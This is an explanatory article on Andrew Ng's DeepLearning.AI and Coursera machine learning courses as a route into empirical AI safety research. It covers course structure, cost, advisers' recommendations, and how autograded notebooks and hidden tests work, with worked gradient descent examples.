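# DeepLearning.AI and Coursera machine learning courses as a way into AI safety research

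## What are these courses, and what does AI safety research ask of a newcomer?

DeepLearning.AI is an online AI education company founded by Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who teaches at Stanford University. Its best-known products are two long series, the Machine Learning Specialization and the Deep Learning Specialization. Coursera, a learning platform that Ng co-founded, uses "Specialization" to mean a series of courses sold together, with one certificate at the end. DeepLearning.AI also publishes short courses, which take roughly one to a few hours and are mostly about building things with language models.

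AI safety research studies how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Experimental researchers work directly with machine learning models, so newcomers to this work have to learn some machine learning first, and many begin with Ng's courses. Ng did not design the courses for them, and nearly everyone who takes the Deep Learning Specialization has some other job in mind. It has more than a million enrolments, while *AI safety technical research*, a career guide from the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, estimates that around 300 people were working on technical ways to reduce existential risk from AI in 2022.

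### The basic ideas

A machine learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers in it, called parameters. Training means using example data to find values for those numbers that make the formula's outputs come out right. The first week of the Machine Learning Specialization covers the simplest case, fitting a straight line. Take a model that predicts y from x by multiplying x by a single parameter, w. Over m examples, a cost function measures how wrong the model is:

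J(w) = (1/2m) × the sum of (w·x − y)² over all m examples

Gradient descent is the procedure that lowers this cost. It computes the slope of J at the current w and moves w a small step downhill:

new w = old w − α × (slope of J at the old w)

The learning rate, α, sets the size of the step. Suppose there is one example, x = 2 and y = 10, and w starts at 3. The model predicts 6, which is 4 too low, and the cost is 8. The slope is (6 − 10) × 2 = −8. With α = 0.1, w moves to 3.8, the prediction rises to 7.6 and the cost falls to 2.88. Training repeats this step many times.

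A neural network is a much larger formula of the same general kind. It has layers of units, and each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passes it through a simple curved or bent function. The weights are the parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. Deep learning is machine learning with networks of many layers.

The transformer is the neural network design behind today's language models. It works on text cut into short pieces called tokens. In each layer, an operation called attention updates the network's numerical description of a token by mixing in information from other tokens, with weights that depend on the text. Basic training adjusts the parameters so that the network predicts the next token well.

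Most people build neural networks with a software library, such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, instead of programming everything from scratch. The user describes the network in Python, and the library works out the slopes and does the arithmetic. Ng's two specializations use TensorFlow, while current safety research mostly uses PyTorch.

### From one Stanford course to a catalogue

In the mid-2000s Ng taught CS229, a Stanford machine learning class that often drew more students than the classroom could hold, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Andrew Ng on How His Updated Machine Learning Specialization Can Help You*. In late 2011 three Stanford professors, including Ng, put their campus courses online for anyone to take. Ng and Daphne Koller founded Coursera in January 2012. *Coursera Sunsets World's Most Popular Online Course* (2022), from the course-tracking site Class Central, reports that more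 than 100,000 people had enrolled in Ng's Machine Learning by the time the course started, and that it had reached 4.8 million learners when Coursera retired it in 2022.

The first course stayed close to the campus original. It required a fair amount of mathematics, and its assignments used Octave, which had become a niche programming language by the end. The three-course Machine Learning Specialization, which DeepLearning.AI produces with Stanford Online, replaced it. The specialization uses Python and adds decision trees and TensorFlow. Ng said the aim was still a deep understanding of machine learning, "but without getting into as much tricky math." Lessons now start with a visual, intuitive explanation and then move to code, and the videos on the underlying mathematics are optional. Class Central judged the new version more vocational than academic, and several commenters on its article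 said Coursera should have kept both.

The Deep Learning Specialization is older than its beginner-level companion. Class Central covered its launch in August 2017, when Ng released it under the new deeplearning.ai name instead of Stanford's. Its five courses cover, in order, basic neural networks, ways to improve them, managing machine learning projects, networks for images, and networks for sequences such as text. A revision in April 2021 moved the assignments to TensorFlow 2 and added newer designs, including transformers in the fifth course.

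The table shows what DeepLearning.AI lists on its pages for the *Machine Learning Specialization* and the *Deep Learning Specialization*. The enrolment figures are from Coursera's pages for the same two courses, as of November 2026.

| | Machine Learning Specialization | Deep Learning Specialization |
|---|---|---|
| Intended learner | People new to AI; early-career software engineers and data analysts | Early-career software engineers and other technical professionals |
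| Prior knowledge | Loops, functions and if/else statements; school arithmetic and algebra | Intermediate Python; ideally basic linear algebra and machine learning concepts |
| Courses | 3 | 5 |
| Listed length | 94 hours 47 minutes | 127 hours 29 minutes |
| Videos | 151 | 194 |
| Graded items | 42 | 43 |
| Enrolment on Coursera | 858,172 | 1,006,550 |

Enrolment figures count sign-ups and don't show how many people finished. They are also inconsistent, since Coursera lists 1,252,688 enrolments for *Supervised Machine Learning*, the first of the three beginner courses, which is far more than it lists for the whole series.

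DeepLearning.AI lists 42 graded items for the Machine Learning Specialization on its learning platform but 11 on its main website. The smaller figure almost certainly counts only programming assignments, while the larger one adds quizzes, some of which take ten or fifteen minutes. For the first course, Coursera lists nine quizzes, two programming assignments and 18 ungraded labs, and the main website lists two graded assignments. The figure of 11 is therefore more useful to someone who wants to know how much graded code they will write. The Deep Learning Specialization has the same discrepancy, with 43 graded items in one place and 26 in another. If the 26 are also all programming assignments, it has more than twice as many as the beginner series.

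The time estimates are also rough. DeepLearning.AI suggests five hours a week for ten weeks for the Machine Learning Specialization, or 50 hours rather than 95. Much of the difference is probably optional material. The series includes 32 ungraded code examples, and those in the first week are listed at an hour each, so skipping them all would save roughly 30 hours. The two estimates nearly agree for the Deep Learning Specialization, where 24 weeks at five hours a week comes to 120 hours. Coursera suggests ten hours a week for both, over two months for the first and three for the second, which is close to the longer estimates.

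DeepLearning.AI has also published short courses since 2023. SK Planet's *휴먼의 'AI 학습'은 이렇게 #2*, a guide on the Korean company's technology blog, describes them as about an hour of video with demonstration code, and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and LangChain among the companies whose engineers teach on the site. One well-known title is *ChatGPT Prompt Engineering for Developers*. Prerequisites vary from course to course. There is no single enrolment figure for the short courses, but *DeepLearning.AI Membership* advertises more than 150 courses of all kinds and over seven million learners. A short course typically shows how to use an existing model or tool, so it complements the specializations more than it competes with them.

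### What is free and what is not

Coursera used to let people "audit" these courses, watching every lecture for free, but it has ended that. Under the change announced in Hannan's *Introducing Coursera's new course preview experience*, the first module of most courses is free, including graded assignments, and learners pay for the rest. Those who cannot afford the fee can still apply for financial aid, which covers some or all of the cost.

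DeepLearning.AI also sells both specializations on its own platform as "Professional Certificates", and what is free there is almost the reverse of what is free on Coursera. In *Introducing DeepLearning.AI Pro*, the letter that launched the company's paid membership, Ng wrote that all course videos remain free to watch. The hands-on labs and practice questions require the Pro membership. This is also true of the short courses. In its answer to *What do I get with the DeepLearning.AI Pro membership*, the company lists quizzes and interactive labs "in all courses" as paid features, along with certificates and saved work.

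So a person with no money can do one module of each course properly on Coursera, or watch everything on DeepLearning.AI without practising. The first option is better for someone heading towards research, because programming is the part of the courses that resembles the work.

Pro costs $30 a month, or $25 a month with annual billing. Coursera charges $49 to $79 a month for a single programme. DeepLearning.AI has listed the Machine Learning Specialization at $49, the same price as the Deep Learning Specialization when it launched in 2017. Coursera Plus, which covers most of the catalogue, normally costs $399 a year or $59 a month, with frequent discounts. At Coursera's suggested pace of ten hours a week, the Machine Learning Specialization comes to about $98 on Coursera and $60 on Pro, and the Deep Learning Specialization to about $147 and $90. At five hours a week, the Deep Learning Specialization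 takes nearly six months and costs close to $300 on Coursera.

Coursera announced a merger with its rival Udemy in December 2025, an all-stock deal worth $2.5 billion according to Axios' *Coursera, Udemy complete merger to build AI-era skills giant* (2026), and completed it on 11 May 2026. Former Coursera stockholders own about 59% of the combined company, and Ng remains chairman of the board. On the day of closing, Coursera (2026) told learners that the two sites would stay separate for the time being, with no change to prices, courses or existing certificates, and that it planned a broader combined catalogue over time. In November it moved to cut about 10% of its staff, according to Eastmoney's *Coursera将裁减约10%的全球员工* (2026). Neither the merger nor the cuts have altered the specializations so far, though prices and access rules are the details most likely to go out of date.

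### What empirical safety research consists of

Safety research ranges from theoretical to empirical. Theoretical work is mostly mathematics and careful argument about systems that may not exist yet. It offers fewer jobs than empirical work, and a course in TensorFlow is little help with it. Empirical work involves experiments on existing models, and Ng's courses could plausibly be useful here. 80,000 Hours describes teams that do a lot of programming and work directly with machine learning models to identify risks and find ways to reduce them.

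Suppose a team suspects that training a chatbot to please its users also makes it more likely to agree with false statements. The team has to choose a model small enough to retrain, collect training examples that reward pleasing answers, and run the training. It also has to write test questions in which the user asserts a falsehood, ask the model these questions before and after training, and score the replies. If the retrained model agrees with falsehoods more often, the training may be the cause. But the questions may have an odd wording that the retrained model happens to respond to, the scoring script may have a bug, or the difference may be small enough to be chance. The team has to check each of these possibilities without an answer key.

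Other projects study a model without changing it. Interpretability researchers examine a network's internals and try to explain its outputs in terms people can understand. Evaluators, such as those at the nonprofit METR, test whether a model has dangerous capabilities. Control researchers design safeguards meant to hold even if the model itself is unsafe. Day to day, researchers in all these areas write code, run it, study the output closely, and decide what to believe.

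80,000 Hours distinguishes two roles in AI safety research. Research contributors mainly carry out the research and need to be very good at programming. Many are software engineers by trade. Research leads propose projects, manage a team and set its direction. They program less but need a stronger grasp of theory and what researchers call taste, a sense of which questions are worth asking and which approaches are likely to work. 80,000 Hours thinks lead roles probably have more impact in general, but it gives more weight to how well a person fits the role.

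The two specializations aim to teach the coding, mathematics and deep learning that both roles build on, the first at a gentler level than the second. Research also requires working independently, which means starting from a question or a paper with no prepared code, choosing the next step, finding one's own errors and judging whether a result is true. A graded exercise in one of Ng's courses comes with the question, much of the code and a program that marks the answer, none of which the team in the chatbot example had.

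Both roles require independence, but the emphasis differs. A lead most needs to choose good questions and next steps. A contributor may be given the question but still has to build the experiment, notice when it has gone wrong and say honestly whether the result means anything. 80,000 Hours gives a shortage of managers as a reason jobs in the field are hard to get, and a newcomer who needs a senior researcher to find every bug uses up time that is already scarce.

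## Where do safety advisers place these courses, and what reasons do they give?

People in AI safety have been writing advice for newcomers for more than ten years, and Ng's courses appear in much of it, nearly always as one of several options for the first stage of study. Advisers seldom criticise the courses by name. Some leave them out, usually without explaining why, so an omission may not mean disapproval.

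### The early recommendations

The warmest endorsement came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that did very little machine learning and worked mainly on mathematical questions about how a reliable reasoning system should behave. In *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, Soares wrote "we highly recommend Andrew Ng's Coursera course" for practical familiarity with machine learning, and suggested a textbook for readers who wanted more theory. The guide has changed little since 2015, so he meant Ng's original course. The course comes near the end of a list of basic subjects, after set theory, logic, probability and statistics. Soares described MIRI's research as much closer to pure mathematics than to practical machine learning, so the course was general background for his readers, who would rarely have to train a network.

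In 2019 and 2022, MIRI added notes to the top of the guide that instead direct newcomers first to material on the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend.

Two other early lists gave the course a smaller place. *Annotated Bibliography of Recommended Materials*, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, includes Ng's lectures as a survey of standard methods, from linear regression to recommender systems. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety syllabus*, from 2016, recommended textbooks and lecture notes first, videos as a supplement, and a Coursera course as a fallback for students whose university didn't teach the subject. 80,000 Hours also advised students to do plenty of exercises, because people who only read or watch tend to overestimate their understanding.

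*Beginning Machine Learning*, a 2018 post, is by a software developer with an engineering degree who followed MIRI's advice and finished Ng's eleven-week course with a grade of 100%. The developer had pictured machine learning as hand-written rules that somehow adjusted one another, and came away understanding it as mathematics applied to data. But the course was easier than expected. The lectures and assignments supplied the equations, including the partial derivatives (the slopes that gradient descent needs), and the developer only had to turn them into code. Most of the effort went into getting the matrix arithmetic right. Being given the formulas felt "vaguely like I was cheating", and one possible next step the developer listed was to build something "without the training wheels of the course".

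This is one developer's view of a course that Coursera has retired, and an experienced programmer would find most beginners' assignments easy. The developer still thought the course was a worthwhile introduction, but makes the complaint about training wheels more clearly than the advisers do in anything they have written about Ng.

### Advice for engineers

By 2018 some safety teams were looking for more engineers, who needed more practical advice. Catherine Olsson, then at Google Brain, wrote 80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018) for people who could already program well enough to pass a Google interview. For the basics she suggested spending a few hours a week on either Google's Machine Learning Crash Course or fast.ai's *Practical Deep Learning for Coders*, which teaches through code and leaves most of the mathematics for later. The guide leaves out Ng's courses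 without giving a reason, although the Deep Learning Specialization had been available for more than a year.

Olsson treated the basics as preparation for learning to implement and debug machine learning algorithms. She expected this next stage to take at least 200 hours of focused work, and more for people with less experience. The learner picks a subfield that matters to a particular lab, reads a few dozen of its key papers, and rebuilds a few of the algorithms those papers depend on. Olsson didn't think learners needed new ideas at this point, or even a safety topic, because well-established algorithms are probably better to learn from. She recommended emailing the team first, so that its manager could steer the learner away from skills the job didn't require.

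Her example was Daniel Ziegler, who had strong software skills but knew only basic machine learning when he decided to aim for OpenAI's safety team. In 2018 he and a housemate spent about six weeks full-time on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. They read 20 to 30 papers, spent two to ten days on each of a handful of algorithms, and debugged one until it performed nearly as well as OpenAI's published code. Ziegler got the job. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the two advised others to "just dive in."

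Ziegler's case is a weaker argument against courses than that advice suggests. He said afterwards that he wished he had spent a little more time on the conceptual and mathematical fundamentals, which a course like Ng's is meant to teach. Unlike most people who dive in, he also had a study partner and guidance on what to study from Dario Amodei, who led the OpenAI safety team.

Rogers-Smith (2022) gives the most exact placement of the Deep Learning Specialization, in *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*. He advised learners to study some Python and university-level mathematics, then take something like fast.ai for practical experience, plus a more conventional course, either Ng's Specialization or Yann LeCun's deep learning course at New York University. He described Ng's as the standard class on the subject. In this plan the Specialization supplies the theory, and learners get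 most of their coding practice elsewhere, although Ng's series does include programming assignments. Advisers that year commonly listed fast.ai first, with Ng's deep learning courses close behind.

Rogers-Smith also called this stage "just the basics". The next stage is replication, which means rebuilding a published method and checking whether it reproduces the main result. He thought replications were essential for research contributors and useful for research leads. His suggestions progress from training a simple network to recognise handwritten digits to writing a transformer from scratch and fine-tuning it with human preferences. He thought someone serious about this could spend a couple of hundred hours on it and should ask a lab for feedback on the plan before starting.

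Advisers recommend replicating papers in place of taking more courses. In 2018, a developer compared replicating a paper to inventing an algorithm "with training wheels", because the learner already knows that the method works and what good performance looks like. A replication still gives the learner much less help than one of Ng's assignments.

ML Safety Scholars, a funded summer programme in 2022, also suggested Ng's machine learning course, but only as optional preparation for people who wanted a head start. *Preparing for ML Safety Scholars* described it as more conceptual and less mathematical than the MIT course that opened the programme. The organisers wanted most participants to work through the MIT material even if they had already studied machine learning, "especially online". This is the closest any of these guides comes to criticising Ng's teaching, and it concerns the amount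 of mathematics. The programme itself used automatically marked questions, with unlimited retries and a button that showed the answer. It spent two weeks on the introduction to machine learning, then three on deep learning and three on safety.

### The case for less preparation

Nanda and Smith gave a much shorter list to people entering mechanistic interpretability, the branch of interpretability that tries to recover a network's actual computation. In *A Barebones Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability Prerequisites*, they argued that newcomers "wildly overestimate" the skills they need before starting. They called fast.ai a good introduction but "a fair bit more effort than is necessary", and recommended a single video by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI. They didn't mention Ng, but their objection to the length of fast.ai would presumably apply to the Deep Learning Specialization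 too.

Nanda and Smith did want people to learn the transformer thoroughly, since a researcher in this field can't treat the model as a black box. They suggested a template notebook, a web page of text and editable code, in which the learner writes a working version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Built-in tests check whether each part works, and the learner may not copy and paste. Nanda and Smith thought that anyone who could complete the notebook basically understood the architecture. They advised people to start research after that and pick up the remaining skills as they went. Nanda, who now leads mechanistic interpretability at Google DeepMind, has since developed his advice into a staged method.

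The 2023 career review from 80,000 Hours is more favorable to these courses. It suggests starting with an animated video series on neural networks and an online textbook, then introductory courses "like fast.ai", Full Stack Deep Learning and "the various courses at deeplearning.ai", followed by university courses for those who want more detail. The current text still mentions deeplearning.ai, and 80,000 Hours has edited it since early 2025, because it uses the name that Britain's AI Security Institute took in February of that year.

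The 80,000 Hours mention of "various" courses isn't very useful, because the word covers both a five-course series on how neural networks work and an hour on writing prompts. More helpfully, 80,000 Hours advises readers to find out how much machine learning a role requires before they spend hundreds of hours studying it, since the amount varies hugely and people learn a great deal on the job. That advice is especially relevant to anyone planning to take both specializations, which together take over 200 hours.

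Other advisers recommend one or two classes, followed by many small research projects with a mentor or capable collaborators.

These guides agree partly because the same people contributed to them. Rogers-Smith thanked Nanda for helping to start his guide and said he had copied material from Olsson, Rohin Shah, Adam Gleave, Dan Hendrycks and others. 80,000 Hours thanked Rogers-Smith and had its article reviewed by Gleave, Shah and Jacob Hilton, whose curriculum it recommends. Hendrycks co-wrote several of the readings for ML Safety Scholars. These contributors are well informed, and several have trained or hired researchers, but the guides aren't fully independent opinions. Their advice rests on experience and judgement, and none of them compares people who took Ng's courses with people who didn't.

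### Lists without the courses

In June 2025 80,000 Hours published 80,000 Hours' *Want to upskill in technical AI safety?*, a list of 67 resources that its career advisers most often recommend. Five entries stand under the heading for courses:

- the curriculum of ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, a bootcamp of four to five weeks whose exercises are free online
- an AI alignment course from BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that teaches AI safety online
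- Karpathy's *Zero to Hero* videos
- Hilton's deep learning curriculum
- Google's machine learning course

Ng's courses are missing from the list, and 80,000 Hours doesn't explain why. It calls the list noncomprehensive, and one of the overviews it links to is its own career review, where the courses do appear. The list includes Google's course, a general introduction with nothing about safety in it, so the advisers can't have been excluding general introductions on principle. It isn't clear from the list whether they prefer a course that is shorter or entirely free, or had room for only one beginner's course and picked Google's, which Olsson had recommended seven years earlier.

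BlueDot Impact asks for even less preparation for its *Technical AI Safety* course. It expects applicants to know roughly how companies train language models and what gradient descent does, and says on the course page that its own two-hour introduction provides enough background. Graduates can then apply for a "Project Sprint", in which they work with an expert on a real contribution to the field. The introduction takes far less time than the Machine Learning Specialization because BlueDot is preparing people to understand safety research, and two hours is too short to learn to train a model.

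Rogero (2026), in *We do not live by course alone*, described advising calls in which people who hope to work on AI safety ask what courses to take next. He often answers, "None; go do stuff instead." He suggests that they choose a topic, set a deadline some weeks away and produce something they can later show to a selective programme such as MATS, a mentored research fellowship.

Rogero is addressing people who have already taken an introductory AI safety course or two and are wondering whether to add ARENA. Someone who has never trained a model is in a different position, and Rogero doesn't mention Ng, Coursera or machine learning fundamentals. His example of just making something is a policy memo on using publicly available information to enforce the European Union's AI Act. Its author wrote it as the final project for an AI safety course, over about a month of part-time work, so it supports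 taking courses that end in a project at least as well as it supports skipping courses.

A commenter called Mahdi, who had worked in technology for 22 years, objected that making things takes time and that Rogero was assuming his readers had time to spare. Mahdi also thought that a few organisations control the field's money and opportunities and ignore people without a "badge" from an institution they recognise. Rogero accepted the first point, replying that people with no slack in their lives shouldn't force themselves and that the post was for everyone else. He rejected most of the second, saying that he had taken direction from a high school dropout and that "the credentials bar is lower than you think." But he conceded that independent work takes slack, savings and a good deal of luck.

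Mahdi's point about time counts against long courses as well as unpaid projects, and learners usually have to pay for the courses. But courses divide the material into small pieces, so someone with a job and children can finish a video and a quiz in an evening. A course is also much easier to return to after a week away than a half-debugged experiment.

### Ng's own advice

Ng also thinks that people should move on from courses to projects. He set out three steps in a newsletter article, *How to Build a Career in AI, Part 1*, and again in the e-book that DeepLearning.AI published in December 2022. People first learn foundational skills, then work on projects, then find a job, with each step building on the one before. They keep learning throughout.

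In *How to Build Your Career in AI*, Ng recommended starting with courses because they are efficient. He wrote that someone could in theory learn machine learning from dozens of web pages, but the pages repeat each other, use inconsistent terms, vary in quality and leave gaps. A good course puts the same material in order. This is a sound argument against scattered reading, but it doesn't show that a course is better than a project.

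In an October 2023 interview at Stanford, published as Stanford eCorner's *Skills for Students with AI Goals* (2023), Andrew Ng said many students want to jump straight in, and some first-year undergraduates try to join a research lab. He thought this was fine, but that coursework was an even more efficient way to learn, particularly for fundamentals. He said students who enter a lab without strong skills can end up labelling data. Asked whether an AI career required technical classes, Ng said "need is too strong", though he encouraged students to take them.

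By the end of 2025, Ng was arguing against developers who tell others to plunge into building without worrying about learning. In his letter *How to Gain New Skills and Sharpen Old Ones*, he called this "bad advice!" He had interviewed job candidates who had reinvented standard ways of splitting documents for a language model to search, or had duplicated existing methods of evaluating AI agents, and he thought a couple of relevant courses would have saved them weeks. He also wrote that courses alone are not enough, just as nobody has become a pilot only by studying how aeroplanes fly.

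Ng's livelihood is tied to selling courses, which is a reason to give his view somewhat less weight. The same applies, less strongly, to advisers who teach or run the alternatives. His examples are still persuasive, but they come from product development, where reinventing a method wastes a company's money. In safety research, people deliberately rebuild known methods as a standard exercise.

Ng and the safety advisers agree on the order, and Rogero's "none" is for people who have already started. The advisers disagree with Ng about reading papers, which he calls optional and ranks well below courses and building. Olsson and Rogers-Smith put papers at the centre of the second stage, because papers are where researchers find methods to rebuild. A learner who followed Ng's advice could become a capable developer without ever trying to rebuild a method from a paper, the exercise those two advisers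 care about most.

They also differ over how long the first stage should last. Ng writes that plunging in is bad advice unless you are "already surrounded by a community of experienced AI developers." Ziegler came close to meeting that condition. Rogers-Smith similarly thought that people learn machine learning most easily inside a research environment, and advised them to study just enough to get into one. Someone studying alone therefore has more reason to finish a course than someone with access to experienced researchers, who can safely cut it short.

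### Four reasons for caution

The advice contains four reasons to limit time on these courses or skip them. Advisers state some of these reasons openly, but they are almost always talking about courses in general.

The advisers' most explicit reason is that courses take time away from projects, which teach more once the learner knows the basics. Olsson, Nanda and Smith and Rogero all say something like this. Evidence could disprove this claim about how much people learn per hour, and Ng believes the opposite about fundamentals.

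Several advisers also care about what the learner can show afterwards. Olsson wanted people to spend their 200 hours partly on building evidence for job interviews. Rogers-Smith suggested publishing the code from a replication and perhaps a blog post about it, and 80,000 Hours says much the same. Google DeepMind, in hiring advice that both quote, asks whether an applicant can reproduce a typical paper. None of this advice mentions Ng's certificates, so it is only an inference that selectors give them little weight. Rogers-Smith does treat courses as some signal, since he tells students who email a professor to mention relevant ones they have taken, though he insists more on replications.

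The third reason, which advisers state only in small part, is that the content is dated or aimed at something else. The organisers of ML Safety Scholars thought Ng's original course was light on mathematics, and its replacement has even less. Nanda and Smith want learners to know transformers deeply, but the Deep Learning Specialization reaches them only in its fifth course. No adviser gives TensorFlow as a reason to avoid Ng's courses. 80,000 Hours says PyTorch is "probably worth learning", and Rogers-Smith told people already comfortable with TensorFlow that they could put off PyTorch until a project or job required it.

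The last reason is that the exercises give so much help that learners finish them without becoming able to work alone. This may be the most serious of the four reasons, since so much of research consists of deciding what to do next, but it has the least support in the advice itself. The 2018 developer, who raised it about the original course, was speaking as a learner, and the advisers mostly like exercises with built-in help. 80,000 Hours thinks the most useful part of a mathematics course is its ordered set of problems, "with some help if you get stuck", rather than its explanations. The GPT-2 notebook that Nanda and Smith recommend checks the learner's code automatically, as Ng's assignments do. But Nanda and Smith insist that the learner write all of the missing code, which amounts to a complete language model by the end of the notebook.

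## What does a learner do in an autograded notebook?

Nearly all the programming in Ng's courses happens in Jupyter notebooks, which are made up of cells of text or code. Pressing Shift and Enter runs the code in a cell and prints the result underneath. In *Jupyter Notebooks*, a four-minute video in the first week of the beginner series, Ng tells learners that this is "the exact same tool" that developers use at many large companies. He is right, but researchers usually start with an empty notebook, while learners on the course open one that is already mostly filled in, which is relevant to the complaint that Ng's exercises give too much help.

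### Labs to run and labs to write

The Machine Learning Specialization has two kinds of notebook. In an optional lab, the code is already written, and the learner runs it one cell at a time and looks at the results. These labs aren't graded. Ng suggests reading each cell, predicting what it will do, running it, and then changing something to see what happens. This is good advice, but the lab doesn't check whether anyone follows it, and a learner can reach the end by only pressing Shift and Enter. A first-year student in *Regarding Optional Labs of Machine Learning course* had studied the code in every lab up to the second week but couldn't remember any of it. The reply was that the labs were "just demonstrations" and that there was no need to memorise the code.

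Graded programming assignments, which Ng calls practice labs, start in the second week. The learner writes part of the code, and an autograder runs it against fixed tests and returns a score. DeepLearning.AI puts the optional labs first so that their sample code makes the graded exercises easier. One reviewer on Coursera wanted no optional labs and wanted every lab to make learners type the code step by step.

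### One exercise from opening to score

In the first graded assignment, the learner fits a straight line to data. The learner opens the notebook in the browser from the course page. The first cells load the software libraries and the data, and text cells then explain the problem and the mathematics. Course staff have split the work into functions, which are small named pieces of a program, and the learner completes them in order. Two of them are compute_cost, which measures how badly the line fits the data, and compute_gradient, which calculates the slopes used in gradient descent.

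Learners fill in a gap in each function, between the comments START CODE HERE and END CODE HERE. Staff lock many of the other cells because a stray change could break the grader. A button below the exercise opens hints, some of which contain code. The Deep Learning Specialization is similar. A mentor in *How are we expected to approach the coding assignments in Course 1?* explained that its notebooks repeat the formulas from the lectures and include template code, so learners write only the lines at the core of each algorithm.

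After filling the gap, the learner runs the cell. Python reports any syntax error immediately. Otherwise, nothing seems to happen until a later cell calls the function on sample inputs and compares its outputs with the correct ones. If they differ, an error message appears in that later cell, which the learner didn't write and can't edit. Two entries in the course forum's *FAQ* explain that the mistake is in the learner's own function further up.

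The Python beginner in *Week 2 Practice Lab Linear Regression* got stuck at this point. Pasting in the code from the hint produced an error. The beginner understood what the code was meant to do, but wrote, "I just don't know where to start". In a second attempt, the beginner typed in the number 97, apparently the number of rows in the lab's data. A mentor replied that the function must work for a dataset of any size and already contained a variable with the right number. The beginner went back through the hints step by step and solved it.

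The learner then saves the notebook and presses Submit. According to *MLS*, a list of troubleshooting tips on the forum, the grader reads the old copy and finds no answer if the learner hasn't saved. The grader runs the functions on different inputs from those in the notebook and gives brief feedback. In *Grade Received*, Sucharita reported scoring 0% on the linear regression lab, which has a pass mark of 80%. The feedback listed the two incorrect functions to check. Mentors could add only general tips because the forum doesn't allow learners to post their code.

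A failed submission carries no penalty. Learners can submit as often as they like, as a mentor confirmed in *Resubmit programming assignment*, and the deadlines are only reminders.

### What the hidden tests catch

Feedback in the Deep Learning Specialization includes log lines from nbgrader, an open-source tool for grading notebooks. According to nbgrader's *Creating and grading assignments*, the teacher writes a complete solution with tests below it and marks the parts that students shouldn't see. The tool removes those parts from the students' copy and puts the hidden tests back when it grades the work. It also reverses any changes to the test cells, since a student could otherwise get full marks by deleting the tests.

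Hidden tests are useful because a function can give the right answer for the wrong reason. In *Course 1 Week 2 not 100 despite all tests being passed*, a learner called lukestiles scored 88 out of 100 on an early Deep Learning Specialization assignment. One function read a variable defined elsewhere in the notebook instead of the data passed to it. That variable happened to hold the same data as the visible test, so the function passed, but it would have given the same answer on new data. A hidden test exposed the bug, which is of a kind that also spoils research code. A mentor checked the code privately and explained the problem, and the learner fixed it and resubmitted.

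nbgrader also lets a human mark written answers, such as a student's interpretation of a result. Marking by hand would be very expensive for courses as large as Ng's. The automatic grader checks what a function returns, and nobody reads the learner's explanation of what the result means.

### Correct code and a bad choice

A small example makes the limit of such tests clearer. Suppose a house of 1,000 square feet sold for $300,000 and one of 2,000 square feet for $500,000. Counting in thousands, the two data points are (1, 300) and (2, 500). The model is a line, f = wx + b, where w is the price of each extra thousand square feet and b is a fixed amount. The cost is half the average squared error, as before, but there are now two slopes:

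slope for w = (1/m) × the sum of (f − y)·x

slope for b = (1/m) × the sum of (f − y)

Here m, the number of points, is 2. If w and b both start at 0, the model predicts 0 for both houses. The errors are −300 and −500, and the cost is (90,000 + 250,000) / 4 = 85,000. The slope for w is (−300 × 1 − 500 × 2) / 2 = −650, and the slope for b is (−300 − 500) / 2 = −400. Both slopes are negative, so gradient descent should increase w and b.

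With a learning rate, or step size, of 0.01, w becomes 6.5 and b becomes 4, and the cost falls to about 79,275. With a step size of 0.8, w jumps to 520 and b to 320, so the model predicts $840,000 for the smaller house and the cost rises to 257,800. The table continues both runs and adds a third.

| Step size | Cost after 1 step | After 2 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 79,275 | 73,935 | about 42,300 |
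| 0.5 | 43,281 | 22,041 | about 106 |
| 0.8 | 257,800 | 781,960 | about 5.6 billion |

The best line has w = 200 and b = 100, which fits both points exactly. With a step size of 0.5, each step overshoots it by less than the last. With 0.8, the overshoot grows and the cost roughly triples at every step, which is called divergence. For these two points, divergence starts at a step size of about 0.58.

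The function that computes the slopes is the same in all three runs and is correct, so a test that calls it with w = b = 0 and checks for −650 and −400 will pass every time. A learner can therefore get full marks for that function without being able to choose a step size or recognise a run that has gone wrong. Ng does cover this in a nine-minute video on the learning rate and an optional lab, but the graded linear regression exercise supplies the step size, so learners don't have to choose one to pass.

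In the forum thread *C2W4 Assignment gradient_descent*, a learner called mejiroalbon had passed all the earlier tests in a DeepLearning.AI assignment, but the last function produced a cost of 10.9 after ten steps, 163 after fifty and 544 after sixty. After seventy steps the program printed "nan", meaning "not a number". The learner asked why. One reply blamed the learning rate, and another suspected a mistake in how the learner had updated the parameters. The learner said the advice had helped, but didn't say which explanation was right. Both fit the numbers, and lowering the learning rate can hide a mistake in the code as well as fix a rate that was too high.

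In *Week 2 tests pass but grader says 1 hidden test fails*, another learner trained a model with Adam, a version of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each parameter. The code passed every test in the notebook, but the model was about 74% accurate. The learner knew this was wrong because the notebook gave an expected accuracy of more than 94%. Without that figure, the learner could easily have mistaken 74% for a reasonable score on a hard problem.

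### The decisions already made

By the time a learner opens one of these notebooks, course staff have usually settled:

- the question, such as whether a straight line can predict a price
- the data, which they have collected, cleaned and loaded
- the split, meaning which examples train the model and which, if any, stay back to test it
- the model and its settings, including the step size
- the measure of success, such as cost or accuracy
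- the baseline, a simpler method to compare the result with
- the order of work, one function at a time
- the stopping point, both for the training run and for the learner

The learner still has to turn formulas into working code, trace errors to their source, and write functions that work on new data. They also decide when to open the hints and whether to keep experimenting after passing. For someone new to Python, this can be a lot of work.

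The two houses show why the other decisions matter. Ten steps of size 0.01 halve the cost from 85,000 to 42,300, but ignoring size and guessing the average price, $400,000, for both houses gives a cost of only 5,000. Training needs 41 steps to beat that guess, and someone who never chose a baseline wouldn't know. When to stop is also a matter of judgement, because how close the line needs to be depends on what it is for. After 1,000 steps the cost is about 3.4 and a graph of it looks flat, but w is still only 195 and b is 108.

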